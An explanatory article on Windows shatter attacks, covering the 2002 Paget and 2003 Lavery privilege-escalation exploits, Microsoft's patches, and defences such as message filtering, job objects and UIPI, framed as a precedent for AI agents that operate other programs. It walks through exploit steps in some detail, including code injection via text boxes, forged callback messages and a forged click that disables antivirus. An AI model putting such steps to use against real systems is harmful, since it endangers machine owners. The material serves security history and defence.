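# Shatter attacks and Windows User Interface Privilege Isolation as precedents for AI agents that operate other programs

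## How do Windows programs receive clicks, keystrokes and commands?

A shatter attack takes over a privileged Windows program by sending messages to its windows. In the first one, which a security researcher published in 2002, an ordinary program sent a few messages to a window of a program with almost unlimited rights, and the more powerful program ran the attacker's code. Microsoft first fixed the message that attack relied on. In Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, it added a general barrier called User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), which stops a less trusted program from operating the windows of a more trusted one.

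Shatter attacks are relevant to AI agents that click and type in other programs because, on Windows, both use the same mechanisms. Lavery (2003) writes in *Win32 Message Vulnerabilities Redux*, a paper for the security firm iDEFENSE, that these mechanisms were designed before security on personal computers was a serious concern.

### Programs and their rights

In Microsoft's simplest definition, a process is an executing program. Each process has its own address space, the range of memory that its code works in, so one program does not ordinarily read or overwrite another's data. A process contains one or more threads, which are sequences of instructions that the processor carries out. Windows delivers each click or keystroke to a particular thread.

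When a user logs on, Windows checks the password and creates an access token, which records the user's identity, the user's groups and a list of privileges. Privileges are special permissions, such as the right to debug other programs. Every process that runs for that user carries a copy of the token. Microsoft's *access tokens* explains that Windows consults the token when a thread performs a privileged task or tries to use a securable object. A securable object is one, such as a file, to which Windows can attach a list of who may do what. If Alice starts a word processor, it can open her files but not the files that Bob has kept private.

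Some programs need more access than an ordinary user has. A virus scanner, for example, must inspect every user's files and should keep running when nobody is logged on. Windows runs such programs as services, background processes that can start with the machine. Each service gets a token from the account its developer or administrator chose for it. The most powerful choice is LocalSystem, an account with no password. Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account* states that this account's token gives access to most objects on the system, and that most services do not need that much power. Even so, most of the operating system's own services ran as LocalSystem in Windows 2000, according to Microsoft's *Managing Service Accounts and Service Account Passwords*.

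### One key press, from keyboard to text box

In Windows programming, a button, scroll bar or text box is usually a window itself, inside a larger one. Each window has a handle, which is a number that identifies it, and a window procedure, which is the function that processes messages sent to it. All windows of the same class share one procedure. Microsoft supplies the procedures for common controls, so programmers write few themselves.

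Windows programs receive clicks, keystrokes and commands as window messages, which are small packets of data with four parts. Microsoft's *About Messages and Message Queues* lists these as the handle of the window, an identifier that gives the message's purpose, and two parameters whose meaning depends on the identifier. For example, the identifier WM_PAINT means that the window must redraw its contents.

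When a user presses the A key in a text box, the keyboard driver receives a scan code, a number for the physical key (0x1E in this case), and translates it into a virtual-key code, which identifies the key's purpose on any make of keyboard. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* describes the next steps. Windows puts both codes into a WM_KEYDOWN message and places it in the system message queue, a single queue for mouse and keyboard input. It then removes messages from that queue one at a time and sends each keystroke to the queue of the thread that created the window with the keyboard focus, which is the one window that currently receives typing.

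The program's thread runs a message loop, a few lines of code that repeatedly fetch the next message from the thread's queue and pass it on. On WM_KEYDOWN, the loop calls the function TranslateMessage, which looks up the key's character, allowing for Shift and Caps Lock, and puts a second message, WM_CHAR, at the head of the queue. The loop then fetches WM_CHAR and passes it to the text box's window procedure, which inserts the letter. When the user releases the key, a WM_KEYUP message takes the same path.

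A program "posts" a message by putting it in a queue like this one, which makes it a queued message. It "sends" a nonqueued message, for which Windows skips the queue and calls the window procedure directly. A program that calls PostMessage continues immediately, while one that calls SendMessage waits for the window procedure to finish and return a result. Any application can call either function, and both can target a window in another process.

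### Reports and orders in the same envelope

WM_KEYDOWN reports that somebody pressed a key, while other messages command a control to do something. EM_LIMITTEXT, for example, sets the largest number of characters that a user can type into a text box (Microsoft, *EM_LIMITTEXT message*). It is identical to EM_SETLIMITTEXT (Microsoft, *EM_SETLIMITTEXT*, 2010). A program would use it when setting up a field for a four-digit PIN. Another command, WM_SETTEXT, replaces the text that a window holds. These commands don't correspond to physical events, and Lavery compares such messages to ordinary function calls, which one part of a program uses to make another part do work.

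Orders and reports have the same four parts, pass through the same functions and end in the same window procedure, which distinguishes them only by the identifier. None of the four parts identifies the sender. The record of a queued message also includes the time and the position of the mouse pointer, but not the program that posted it. Lavery concludes that a window receives the same thing whether a message comes from the operating system or is forged by a hostile program.

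The missing return address mattered more because, before Vista, Windows did not check a sender's rights before delivering a message between programs on the same desktop. *Shatter-proofing Windows*, a Hewlett-Packard Laboratories paper by Close, Karp and Stiegler, demonstrated this with a test program that obtained the handle of a text field in another process. The test program set the field's text limit to 4, though the program that owned the field had not requested any such limit. When the user tried to type a fifth character, the machine beeped and refused it.

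Files and desktops are securable objects in Windows, but individual windows are not, as Close and colleagues note. When a program opens a file, Windows can compare the program's token with the file's list of permissions. A window has no such list, so a text box that belonged to a LocalSystem service acted on messages from any user's program that could reach it. Since Vista, according to Microsoft's *SendMessage function (winuser.h)*, a process can send messages only to processes of equal or lower integrity level, a trust rank that Windows assigns to each process.

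### Sessions, window stations and desktops

The windows a program can reach depend on where it runs. A session holds what belongs to one logon, including window stations. Each window station contains a clipboard and desktops, and each desktop contains windows. The interactive window station, which is always named WinSta0, also contains the keyboard, mouse and display. Microsoft's *Window Stations* adds that no other window station can show anything to the user or receive input. Scorpio Software's *Window Stations and Desktops* (2023) includes output from a real machine that lists WinSta0, then a desktop named Default, then the windows on that desktop.

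Microsoft's *Desktops* describes the three desktops that WinSta0 has by default. Programs that the user starts run on the Default desktop, and a password-protected screen saver runs on its own. Windows shows the Winlogon desktop when the user logs on or presses Ctrl+Alt+Del and, from Vista onwards, when it asks the user to approve administrator rights for a program. Only one desktop at a time, called the interactive desktop, is visible and receives input.

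Messages pass only between processes on the same desktop. The Winlogon desktop is fairly well isolated because Windows admits only a handful of accounts there, including LocalSystem, so an ordinary program cannot get in to press the approval button. Isolation between a user's other desktops is much weaker. Close and colleagues created a second desktop, opened three windows on it, and wrote a program that needed no privileges to open this desktop by name, move its own thread there and minimise all three windows.

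Services normally run on a window station without a screen, where clicks, keystrokes and commands from the user's desktop can't reach them. Microsoft made an exception for interactive services, which could show windows to the user. In *interacting with services*, Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman traces the exception to Windows NT 3.1, where components such as printer drivers wanted to show a dialog, and calls it "a spectacularly bad idea". Services have always run in session 0, and until Vista the first user to log on was placed there too, which made the exception easy to use.

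Microsoft (2002) acknowledged in its security bulletin on the shatter attack that, by default, several processes with LocalSystem rights shared the interactive desktop with whatever the user chose to run. Microsoft advised developers to avoid this. Its *Interactive Services* warns that any other application on the interactive desktop can interact with such a service's window, which exposes the service to everything the logged-on user runs. A user could exploit this exposure without any attack software. If a LocalSystem service opened a command window to run a batch file, the user could press Ctrl+C to stop the batch file and get a command prompt with LocalSystem's rights.

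Windows Vista moved users out of session 0. According to Microsoft's *Service Changes for Windows Vista*, that session now holds only services and other programs that run without a user at the screen, the first person to log on gets session 1, and services and applications can no longer post or send messages to each other. This separated services from users' applications, but programs with different rights still shared the user's session, such as an installer running as administrator next to a web browser. UIPI separates those programs.

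### Operating another program from software

A program can operate another program's interface by posting or sending it window messages, generating input with the SendInput function, or using UI Automation.

Window messages are the most direct of these methods. The sending program needs only the handle of the button or text box. The control need not have the focus or even be visible, because a posted message skips the driver and the system queue and goes straight to the target thread's queue. The method works well for older programs, in which each control is a window, but poorly for web browsers, which typically draw a page's buttons and fields inside one large window, without a separate handle for each.

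SendInput acts at an earlier stage, inserting key presses, mouse movements and clicks into the same stream that the keyboard and mouse feed. Windows then routes them just as it routed the A key above. They are synthetic input in the strict sense, because no hardware produced them, and they work on almost anything that a person could click. The drawback is that the caller does not choose the recipient. Keystrokes go to whichever window has the focus at that moment, so if a dialog pops up halfway through a sentence, the rest goes into the dialog.

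UI Automation lets programs find interface elements by description instead of by coordinates. Microsoft built it for assistive software, such as screen readers for blind users, and for automated testing. It presents a program's interface as a tree of elements, each with a type, a name and the actions it supports. The calling program can search the tree for a button named "Save" and invoke it without moving the pointer or pressing a key, and code on the target's side carries out the action. A client can also read the tree without acting on the interface. Window messages allow this kind of reading only one control at a time, and SendInput does not allow it at all.

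A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads the screen or the interface tree and operates programs through their graphical interfaces. Because it can't physically use a mouse or keyboard, on Windows an ordinary process has to deliver the model's clicks and typing as synthetic input, UI Automation calls or window messages.

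## How did the 2002 shatter attack work?

On 6 August 2002, a security researcher announced an attack that let a Windows 2000 guest user, who had almost no rights, gain LocalSystem's rights through the antivirus program Network Associates VirusScan 4.5.1. The program's console, the window in which users controlled the scanner, ran as LocalSystem on the user's own desktop.

Paget (2002) announced the attack in *White paper*, a message to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published security flaws. The message pointed to a longer paper, which came with a small program called Shatter that gave this kind of attack its name. The paper's page is now offline, but The Register's news report *Win32 API utterly and irredeemably broken* quotes it at length. The author signed the message Chris Paget and now goes by Kristin Paget, according to The Next Web's *Apple hires whitehat hacker who helped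 Microsoft probe and secure Windows Vista* (2012). Microsoft later hired her to test Vista's security, and TechRadar's *Apple's newest security expert is a pro at hacking Windows* credits her small team with finding enough to delay Vista's release.

The attacker had to log on and run a program, either at the machine or over Terminal Services, which gives remote users a desktop on a shared server. Microsoft added in *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (2002) that the attacker gained rights only on that machine and none on the network domain. Shared computers were therefore the most exposed. Paget warned internet cafés in particular in *Shatter attacks*, a follow-up published by Help Net Security two weeks after the first paper.

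### The four stages

The attacker's program first finds a text box in the privileged program. Windows gives the handles of the windows on a desktop to any program there that requests them. According to Microsoft's support article *Security, services and the interactive desktop in Windows*, every program on the interactive desktop can reach even the windows that do not appear on the screen. A guest's program could therefore find the text box in VirusScan's console as easily as one of its own.

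Text boxes often have a length limit, and the attacker's text could exceed it, so the attacker's program sent the box the message that changes the limit. The limit restricted what a user could type, but the box accepted a new limit from any sender, as in the test by Close and colleagues.

Next, the attacker puts a series of processor instructions into the box, for example by pasting them. The text box belongs to VirusScan, so Windows stores its contents in VirusScan's address space. Separate address spaces don't prevent this, because a text box is designed to accept content from outside the program. Text and instructions are both numbers in memory, and Windows at the time did not prevent the processor from running numbers that a program had stored as text. Lavery considers this stage generally very easy, because an attacker can craft almost any kind of user input so that it also forms valid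 instructions.

VirusScan now has an odd piece of text in one of its fields but otherwise works normally. The text does nothing until something makes the program run it.

The attacker's program does this with a message called WM_TIMER. A Windows program can set a timer to repeat a job at intervals, such as updating a clock. It can also give Windows the address of a callback, a function to run each time the interval ends. Windows then generates a WM_TIMER message at the end of each interval, and the program uses the address in the message's second parameter to find the callback in its memory.

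The attacker's program sends VirusScan a fake WM_TIMER message that gives the address of the text instead of a callback's address. VirusScan then runs the text as code with LocalSystem rights. Microsoft's security bulletin on the attack, *Flaw in Windows WM_TIMER Message Handling Could Enable Privilege Elevation* (2002), confirms that this worked even if the target program had never set a timer. Windows did not check the address in the message against the callbacks the program had registered.

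WM_TIMER messages go through the message queue, where a program can discard them. Paget at first believed that they bypassed the queue, so that a program had no chance to reject them, but the follow-up on Help Net Security corrects this. If a program had no code of its own for WM_TIMER, Windows' default window procedure handled the message and jumped to the address. A program's author therefore had to know about the danger and write code to prevent it.

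Sending the address of a function in a message makes sense within one program, but each program has its own address space, so the address doesn't mean the same thing in another program. Lavery explains that Windows handles this for most messages by copying the data at the address. For example, when one program sets the text of another's window, the message holds the address of the new text, and Windows copies the text to the receiver. Windows reads the text before it delivers the message, so an invalid address crashes the sending program and leaves the target unharmed. Windows cannot copy a function this way, so it passed the address on unchanged, and the receiver ran whatever its own memory held at that address.

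The attacker also had to know where the text was in VirusScan's memory. Paget found this out with a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. An approximate location was enough because a long text covers many addresses, which is one reason the length limit mattered.

The Register's reporter thought the method looked workable but had not tried it. In September 2002, Microsoft confirmed that the paper described the effect correctly and that the attack could give a user complete control of the system, but it disputed Paget's account of where the flaw lay.

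### Two ingredients

According to Lavery, an attacker who wants to use another program's rights in this way must get instructions into the privileged program's memory and then make the program run them. In the VirusScan attack, the attacker inserted the instructions through a text box and used a WM_TIMER message to run them.

The content entered VirusScan's text box as if the user had typed it. VirusScan could not tell whether the text came from the keyboard or from another program, and it had no particular reason to check, since text is harmless to a program that treats it as text. The trigger was unusual because it made VirusScan run the text as code.

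The attacker's code and the WM_TIMER message that ran it did not have to go to the same window. In the follow-up on Help Net Security, Paget describes a programmer who tried to show that filtering messages would solve the problem. His test program discarded WM_TIMER messages sent to its text box but not those sent to the larger window around it. Paget broke into the program in less time than it took to write him an explanation.

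Paget's follow-up suggests that content could also enter a program's memory through files, network connections and the captions of windows and buttons, all of which the program may read during normal work. Another attack from 2002 needed no text box. NVD's *CVE-2002-1230*, the US National Vulnerability Database entry for the WM_TIMER flaw, describes an attack program called GetAd, which gained LocalSystem's rights through the NetDDE Agent, a part of Windows that helps programs exchange data over a network. GetAd first sent WM_COPYDATA, a message normally used to pass a block of data from one program to another, and then sent WM_TIMER.

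The NetDDE Agent was Microsoft's own software, so a machine could be vulnerable without VirusScan. On a default installation of Windows 2000, Paget found two hidden windows on the user's desktop that belonged to winlogon.exe, the process that handles logging on, and one of them was the NetDDE Agent's. Georgi Guninski, another researcher, found that a user could also send the machine a pop-up network message, which appeared in a window belonging to another critical system process.

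Paget also claimed that an attacker doesn't need a window, because Windows lets a program post a message directly to a thread that has a message queue. According to the follow-up, sending enough false timer messages to a system process this way eventually crashed the whole machine, and with more effort the method could run an attacker's code. The evidence for this is weaker than for the VirusScan attack, because Paget refused to release the code and told readers to take her word for it or write their own.

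Some triggers depend on a mistake in the privileged program. eWeek's *Shattering Windows*, a trade-press article published more than a year after Paget's paper, describes an attack on a program that has set aside only enough memory for the text its box was meant to hold. The attacker raises the box's text limit and sends a longer text, which spills into neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common programming error that can let an attacker take control of a program. The attacker doesn't need to send a message containing a function's address, but the attack works only if the programmer relied on the box to enforce the limit.

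### Pressing the program's own buttons

An attacker does not always need to inject code into the target program. *Exploits & Information about Shatter Attacks* (Paget, 2003), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, includes an example that switches off Norton AntiVirus 2003 by impersonating the user. The attacker's program finds the antivirus window and its "Disable" button, then sends the window the message that clicking the button would produce. The antivirus program responds as if the user had clicked it.

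This attack needs only one of Lavery's ingredients, because it uses an action already built into the target program. The attacker can do only what the program's interface offers, whereas injected code can do anything the program's account permits. For some purposes, the interface is enough. Paget's follow-up mentions programs that keep their own lists of users and grey out the buttons a given user may not press. Another program on the desktop can send a message that re-enables such a button, so greying it out does little more than stop honest users from pressing it.

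In these cases, the two programs may even have the same Windows privileges. Paget's example is a personal firewall, a program that controls which other programs may use the network, set to allow only Internet Explorer. A malicious program that takes control of Internet Explorer can send its own traffic through the browser, because the firewall allows traffic from Internet Explorer. Both programs run under the same user's account, so neither has higher privileges for Windows to protect. Paget therefore objected to describing shatter attacks only as a way for users to gain extra privileges. The 2003 slides conclude that neither users nor the programs behind the interface can trust it.

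Paget contrasted Windows with X11, the window system common on Unix computers. X11 messages notify a program of events but do not order it to do anything. X11 also flags messages that another program has generated, so that the receiver can ignore them.

In the follow-up, Paget also acknowledges that the first account of X11 was incomplete and recommends that readers with detailed questions look elsewhere.

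### Lavery's attack on patched systems

Microsoft's December 2002 patch stopped Windows from running a timer callback that the program had not registered. Lavery calls this an easy fix, since Windows only had to check the list of registered callbacks it already kept. In July 2003 he showed that the patch had left at least one other trigger in place.

He searched Microsoft's documentation for other messages that carry the address of a function and found several. He chose EM_SETWORDBREAKPROC. A text box has a built-in rule for deciding where words begin and end, and a program can replace that rule by sending the text box this message with the address of its own function. This is useful for languages that do not put spaces between words.

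In Lavery's demonstration, his program first placed the attacker's instructions in a text box of the privileged program, as Paget's had. It then sent EM_SETWORDBREAKPROC, a message that sets the address of the function a text box uses to find the edges of words, and supplied an address where the instructions probably lay. Finally, it sent a message falsely reporting a double-click on the text. A double-click selects a word, so the text box tried to call the function that finds the word's edges and ran the attacker's instructions instead.

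The second-to-last message prepares the trigger without running anything, and the last message, which reports an ordinary double-click, sets it off. A filter that blocked only suspicious messages would let the double-click through.

With this method Lavery gained higher privileges through four products:

| Product | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Kerio Personal Firewall 2.1.4 | controls which programs may use the network |
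| Sygate Personal Firewall Pro 5.0 | controls which programs may use the network |
| McAfee VirusScan 7.0 | detects viruses |
| WinVNC 3.3.6 and its derivatives | lets a person operate the computer from another one |

Three of the four were security products, which need both extensive rights and a way to show the user warnings and settings. All four ran as privileged services with windows on the interactive desktop, which Microsoft advised against. VirusScan, one of the four, was vulnerable through a different message from the one Paget had used against an earlier version nearly a year before.

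Lavery's program was a test tool whose user had to find the instructions in the target's memory with a debugger and type in their address. A wrong address crashed the target. He argued that the attack would be simple to automate, because an attacker could fill many text boxes with very long texts until almost any guess at the address succeeded, and that a virus could use it. He did not build an automated version. He also expected almost any privileged program with more than a trivial interface to be vulnerable. He was extrapolating from four products, but with good reason, because the weakness was in a standard Windows control that most such programs include.

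Lavery was more critical of Paget's original list of alternatives to WM_TIMER, finding that the examples rested on conjecture and did not work as described. Many messages that look dangerous carry the address of a piece of data, and Windows copies that data safely between processes. Only the address of a function gives the attacker a direct trigger. Paget was still right that filtering WM_TIMER would not end the attacks, and Lavery's own demonstration is the best evidence for this.

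Paget's 2003 slides contain a better list. It includes EM_SETWORDBREAKPROC, messages that tell a list or tree control which function to use to sort its entries, and messages that tell a text control which function to use to load or save a long text. Each lets a programmer supply a function that customizes how a standard control does a job. Paget describes these triggers as highly reliable and calls any program with a multi-line text box, a list view or a tree view "trivially exploitable". The slides list separately a weaker group of messages, which may make a program fail by giving it unexpected input. Those depend on some further error in the program, and for one of them Paget claims only that it "might be exploitable".

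### Earlier warnings

Paget presented the work as the first public example of a new class of attacks, comparable to the buffer overflow, a type of error found in many vendors' programs. In the same message, Paget acknowledged that people had discussed such flaws on Bugtraq before, but knew of no earlier working attack that anyone could examine.

The same day, Howie (2002) replied in *RE: White paper* that people had already discussed this class of attack. Another reply pointed to work by Symeon Xenitellis, a postgraduate student at Royal Holloway, University of London. In *A New Avenue of Attack*, Xenitellis argued that attackers can use events against programs that respond to them, just as attackers already used network data against programs that read it. In a related paper, *Security Vulnerabilities in Event-Driven Systems*, he found that many of these weaknesses follow the same principles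 as buffer overflows.

Microsoft said in September 2002 that it had published in 1994 its first support article on the exposure of privileged services on the interactive desktop. That was a year after Windows NT 3.1 introduced the programming interface that Paget attacked. A developer could limit a service's rights without knowing anything about timers, and Microsoft's statement does not show that it knew in 1994 that a single message could make an exposed program run code of the sender's choice.

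Paget believed that Microsoft had known about the flaw for some time, citing testimony by Jim Allchin, a Microsoft executive, in the US government's antitrust case against the company. Allchin testified about three months before the paper, and his comments prompted the research. According to The Register's mocking account, he said that national security would suffer if people understood the flaws in Windows messaging well enough. His testimony suggests that Microsoft knew of some weakness in the messaging system in 2002, but it does not show which one.

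Two weeks later, Paget conceded on Help Net Security that the ideas were not new. But she said that for every email calling them well known and well documented, she had received twenty from people who had never heard of them. She wrote that Network Associates had certainly not known about the problem, however well Microsoft claimed to have documented it.

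## Was the flaw in Windows or in the privileged programs?

By September 2002 Microsoft accepted that Paget's attack worked, but not that Windows was at fault. The disagreement was about who was responsible for stopping one program from sending commands to a more privileged one. If developers were responsible, Network Associates had to repair VirusScan and every other vendor had to check its own products. If the operating system was responsible, Microsoft had to change how Windows delivered messages, which could break programs that relied on the old behaviour.

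### The case against the vendors

In his same-day reply to Paget, Howie granted that Microsoft had some responsibility but put most of the blame on the vendor that had opened a LocalSystem window on a user's desktop. He knew of no Microsoft program that made this mistake, but Paget soon found that winlogon.exe did.

Microsoft first told Paget that a computer was already compromised if an attacker could run a shatter attack on it. *Win32 Shatter Attack and the Laptop of the Month* (Thurrott, 2002) quotes an email in which a Microsoft representative cited two of the company's "Ten Immutable Laws of Security". Under these laws, a computer stops being yours once an attacker persuades you to run a program on it or gets unrestricted physical access to it. Paget replied that internet cafés, libraries and companies that rented out Microsoft Office over Terminal Services all give strangers a desktop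 on purpose. Windows has restricted accounts so that such people can use a machine without taking it over, and Microsoft's argument, taken literally, would make those accounts pointless. Thurrott had found the argument reasonable until he spoke to Paget.

Microsoft made a better argument in its September statement. It said that all services on the interactive desktop are peers that can make requests of each other, so each in effect has the rights of the most powerful one there. On this view, Windows had never promised to separate programs within a desktop. The flaw lay in any LocalSystem service that a developer put there, because the service shared its rights with every other program on the desktop. Microsoft admitted that a small number of its own services also ran with inappropriately high privileges and promised to patch them. It was considering changes to Windows that would make such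 services "more difficult although not impossible" to exploit.

Chris Wysopal, research director at the security consultancy @stake, blamed developers for a different failing. In Fisher's *Flaw or Not, Microsoft to Patch Services Problem* (2002), he argues that developers should treat window messages as untrusted input, like network traffic, and that a privileged program should filter whatever it receives from less privileged users. He saw no flaw in the Windows security model, because a developer could write a program that resisted the attack. Microsoft advised keeping powerful programs off the user's desktop or stopping others from abusing their privileges, while Wysopal focused entirely on checking what those programs received.

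### The case against Windows

In a follow-up on Help Net Security, Paget responded to the objection that this was a VirusScan problem by saying, "Technically, it's both." Paget compared Windows messaging to the standard library of the C programming language. Some functions in that library copy text without checking that it fits, which makes it easy for a programmer to create a buffer overflow by forgetting to check. In the same way, VirusScan's excessive rights exposed a weakness in Windows, which delivered messages without authenticating them. Paget ultimately blamed Microsoft for a system that was easy to use and program for, and therefore easy to break into.

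This comparison understates Paget's case. Once aware of the danger, a C programmer can measure the text before copying it, whereas a Windows programmer can inspect a message's contents but can't find out who sent it. Wysopal's comparison with network traffic has a similar weakness. A server can require a password before acting on a stranger's request, but a program can't require one before every click, and a forged click looks the same as one from the user, whose clicks the program is supposed to act on.

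Lavery, writing in July 2003, agreed that Windows had a design flaw. He thought only the operating system or the program that owns a dialog should normally be able to change the values in it. He considered the flaw minor in practice, though, and put the main blame on programmers. Unix developers had known for years that a privileged program is risky when ordinary users can interact with it, and he thought Windows developers should know it too. He also wrote that it was unreasonable to condemn Windows because some of its features were old. But he did not hold to this view throughout, since he also predicted that most privileged programs with a real interface would be vulnerable because deficiencies in Windows itself make the attack possible.

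### Microsoft changes its mind

Microsoft released its patch for the WM_TIMER flaw on 11 December 2002 with security bulletin MS02-071. The patch made Windows reject unregistered timer callbacks and changed how several of Microsoft's own programs handled messages. Windows XP Service Pack 1 already had the timer fix, but Microsoft recommended the patch to its users too, for the other changes. Windows 2000 and XP received further protections that the older design of Windows NT 4.0 did not allow.

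Even this narrow patch made some Windows NT 4.0 machines fail, and Microsoft replaced it in February 2003. In April it also replaced the patch for the Terminal Server edition, because the installer had put the wrong files on machines with several processors.

One question in the bulletin's FAQ suggests that Microsoft seems to have changed its opinion since its September statement. The answer begins, "We have." Microsoft explained that it had first blamed the problem solely on mixing privileges on one desktop. After a deeper investigation, it concluded that a highly privileged program can safely share a desktop with less privileged ones if it vets every request before acting on it. It still advised developers to take extreme care, but it now named the flaw in WM_TIMER as the real cause.

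A program can vet a request only if it examines the request before anything acts on it. When a virus scanner receives a command to stop scanning, for example, its code can check whether the current user may do that and refuse if not. WM_TIMER bypassed such checks because Windows' default window procedure normally acted on the message before the program's own code could make a decision. A program that vetted every command it offered could therefore still run an attacker's instructions.

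A developer who knew about the problem could have made a program discard WM_TIMER messages. But a program that used timers would have had to tell real messages from forged ones, while Windows could check the callbacks for every program at once. For this message, Microsoft was right to revise its position and treat the flaw as one in Windows.

In the bulletin, Microsoft also reported finding several of its own privileged programs whose vetting it could improve, but it concluded that an attacker could not subvert any of them without WM_TIMER. This conclusion proved wrong less than seven months later.

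### Two bulletins from 2003

*Microsoft Utility Manager Local Privilege Escalation* (Paget, Anley and Hammad, 2003) described an attack on Utility Manager, the part of Windows 2000 that starts and stops accessibility aids such as the screen reader and the on-screen keyboard. Any user could open Utility Manager by pressing the Windows key and U, even at the login prompt, and it ran as LocalSystem on that user's desktop. Its main window showed the aids in a standard list control. The attacker triggered the planted instructions with LVM_SORTITEMS, a message that supplies the function for sorting such a list. The researchers noted that this choice of message was the only substantial difference from the 2002 attack.

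They had told Microsoft about the flaw on 30 April 2003, and Microsoft released the patch on 9 July. Microsoft's *Flaw in Windows Message Handling through Utility Manager Could Enable Privilege Elevation* (2003) attributed the flaw to Utility Manager, which had failed to validate its messages. Perhaps Microsoft had not examined this program the year before, since it does not run until somebody opens it. Paget's slides for Black Hat that summer quote the December claim directly above the news of the Utility Manager flaw.

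In October Microsoft patched another fault of this kind, this time in code that Windows supplies to other programs. Microsoft's *Buffer Overrun in the ListBox and in the ComboBox Control* (2003) describes a function, called by the standard list box and drop-down list controls, that did not properly check the values in a certain message. A malformed message could therefore make a program run an attacker's code. Any high-privilege program that used either control was at risk, including programs from other companies, whose developers had not written the faulty function and had no particular reason to distrust it.

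The same faulty function was in Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003, but Microsoft rated the flaw Important on Windows 2000 and Low on the others. On Windows 2000, an attacker could use it against Utility Manager to gain LocalSystem's rights. On XP and Server 2003, Utility Manager ran with the logged-on user's rights, so taking it over gave the attacker no extra rights, and NT 4.0 did not have the program. The mistake was in Windows, but the damage depended on whether a powerful program had a window on the user's desktop. Microsoft could have prevented most of the harm by following its own original advice.

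### Changing Windows or filtering messages

Paget announced the attack in 2002 as one Microsoft could not fix. By 2003 Paget had worked out some possible fixes, and the Black Hat slides list the drawbacks of each.

Windows could block messages between processes unless a list of permissions allowed them, much as it protects files. The list could name particular users or processes. But many programs have good reasons to send messages to others, and Paget expected many of them to break, including the encryption program PGP. In a variant, administrators would decide which programs were acceptable, but they would have to know which programs depended on messages from which others. Paget did not consider this kind of blocking a complete solution.

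The remaining proposal would tell programs where a message came from and let them decide whether to act on it. Paget suggested extending GetMessage, the function a program uses to fetch its next message, to identify the sending process or, as in X11, flag messages generated by software. Existing programs would keep working but would gain no protection until their developers rewrote them. Paget was also unsure whether the core of Windows tracked the sender. Lavery's paper points to another gap. GetMessage fetches only queued messages, so its replacement would not retrieve those sent with SendMessage.

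Lavery's preferred solution needed no change to Windows. A developer could leave the privileged work in a service without windows and give the user a separate program with ordinary rights, which would pass requests to the service. The service would still have to check those requests, but they would arrive through a channel its developer had designed instead of through every text box and list in a window. Lavery acknowledged that rebuilding existing products would take significant effort, so he also tried to protect them as they were.

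A program can easily filter queued messages because its own message loop handles them and can discard them. Nonqueued messages are harder to filter because Windows let a program inspect them before they arrived but not reject them. Lavery therefore wrote a small library that replaces a program's window procedures with his own. His procedure drops any message whose identifier is on a list and passes the rest to the original procedure. With this library loaded, the four products he had broken into resisted his attack without changes to their source code.

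A comment in the library's code describes the result as "shatter resistant not shatter proof". Some messages reach a dialog before the filter is in place, although Lavery thought this would be hard to exploit. The list also applies to the whole program, so the program loses any function of its own that needs a blocked message. Lavery's main reservation was that a filter can stop only obviously dangerous messages, and a program may still mishandle one that looks safe. Paget objected to such filters on principle because they block what is known to be bad and let everything else through. Paget said this was why attackers kept finding new ways to get JavaScript past Hotmail's filters, and thought a filter should admit only what is known to be good.

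Neither kind of filter helps against an attacker who presses the program's own buttons, because a program has to accept the message that its button produces, as Norton AntiVirus did, or the button will not work.

### The Hewlett-Packard experiments

Microsoft assumed in its advice that developers could keep programs with different rights apart. Close and colleagues could not do this in Polaris, their defence against viruses. Polaris ran ordinary applications in restricted user accounts, so that a virus in one could not reach the user's other files, but the user still had to see all the applications on one screen. In 2005 the researchers described the ways of separating them that they had rejected and one that mostly worked.

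The researchers rejected separate desktops after their test with the minimised windows. The test program could open another desktop without privileges, at least within one window station, although Paget had believed privileges were required. The researchers called Microsoft's advice incomplete at best. Separate window stations would not work either, because a window cannot move from another station to WinSta0, where the user could see it.

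Running each application in its own Terminal Services session would have isolated it well enough, since each session has its own window station with a display. But this required the server edition of Windows, which cost $1,000, plus extra licences beyond the first five, while Windows XP Professional cost $300. Many companies had also spent long hours testing their software on the desktop edition and would have had to start again. Virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer in software, isolated programs well, but a copy of VMware cost almost $200 and each running machine needed at least 128 megabytes of memory. Lighter systems that share one machine among several copies of an operating system did not yet support desktop Windows.

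All of these options also disrupted the way people work, because applications in separate environments can't easily overlap on one screen. The researchers considered copying a picture of each window onto the user's desktop and forwarding clicks and keystrokes to the real window elsewhere. A hostile message sent to the picture would not reach the program behind it. They judged that this would take major effort and pose serious risks to speed and usability.

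Their solution was the job object, a feature Windows already had. A job object groups processes so that Windows can apply common limits to them. A process can't leave its job, and the programs it starts normally join the same one. One limit stops processes in the job from using the handles of windows that belong to processes outside it.

The researchers repeated the step of the shatter attack that changes a text box's length limit, but from inside such a job. The attacking program still obtained the text box's handle, but its message failed with an error and the user could type as much as before. Giving the program a window handle from outside the job did not help either. Finally, they posted messages directly to a thread, as Paget had recommended for processes without windows, but the receiving thread silently dropped them.

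Close and colleagues concluded that the restriction defeats all shatter attacks. Their thread test supports this conclusion less than the other tests do, because they attributed its result to the ordinary behaviour of message queues and not to the job. The method also protects a machine only from programs that somebody has already put in a job. Its advantage over Lavery's filter is that it restricts the sender, so developers of privileged programs need not change anything or guess which messages are dangerous.

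Most applications ran normally under the restriction, but the tests turned up two faults in Windows. Programs in a job could paste pictures from the clipboard but not text, which the researchers took to be a bug. The second fault was more serious. According to Microsoft's documentation, a message broadcast from a job to all top-level windows should reach only the windows in that job, but on Windows XP it also reached windows outside. When a test program in a restricted job broadcast the message that closes a window, every open window on the machine closed. The researchers considered this an annoyance in itself, but it showed that messages could leave the job, and an attacker might use others in the same way. Lavery's attack would not have worked through this gap unchanged, because a broadcast does not go directly to the text boxes inside a window.

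When the researchers reported the broadcast fault, Microsoft forwarded it to the product team as a bug, said it did not appear to be a security vulnerability, and asked for details of how an attacker might exploit it. Close and colleagues were surprised that getting around a restriction did not count as a vulnerability, though they found this consistent with Microsoft's first response to Paget.

### How the claims held up

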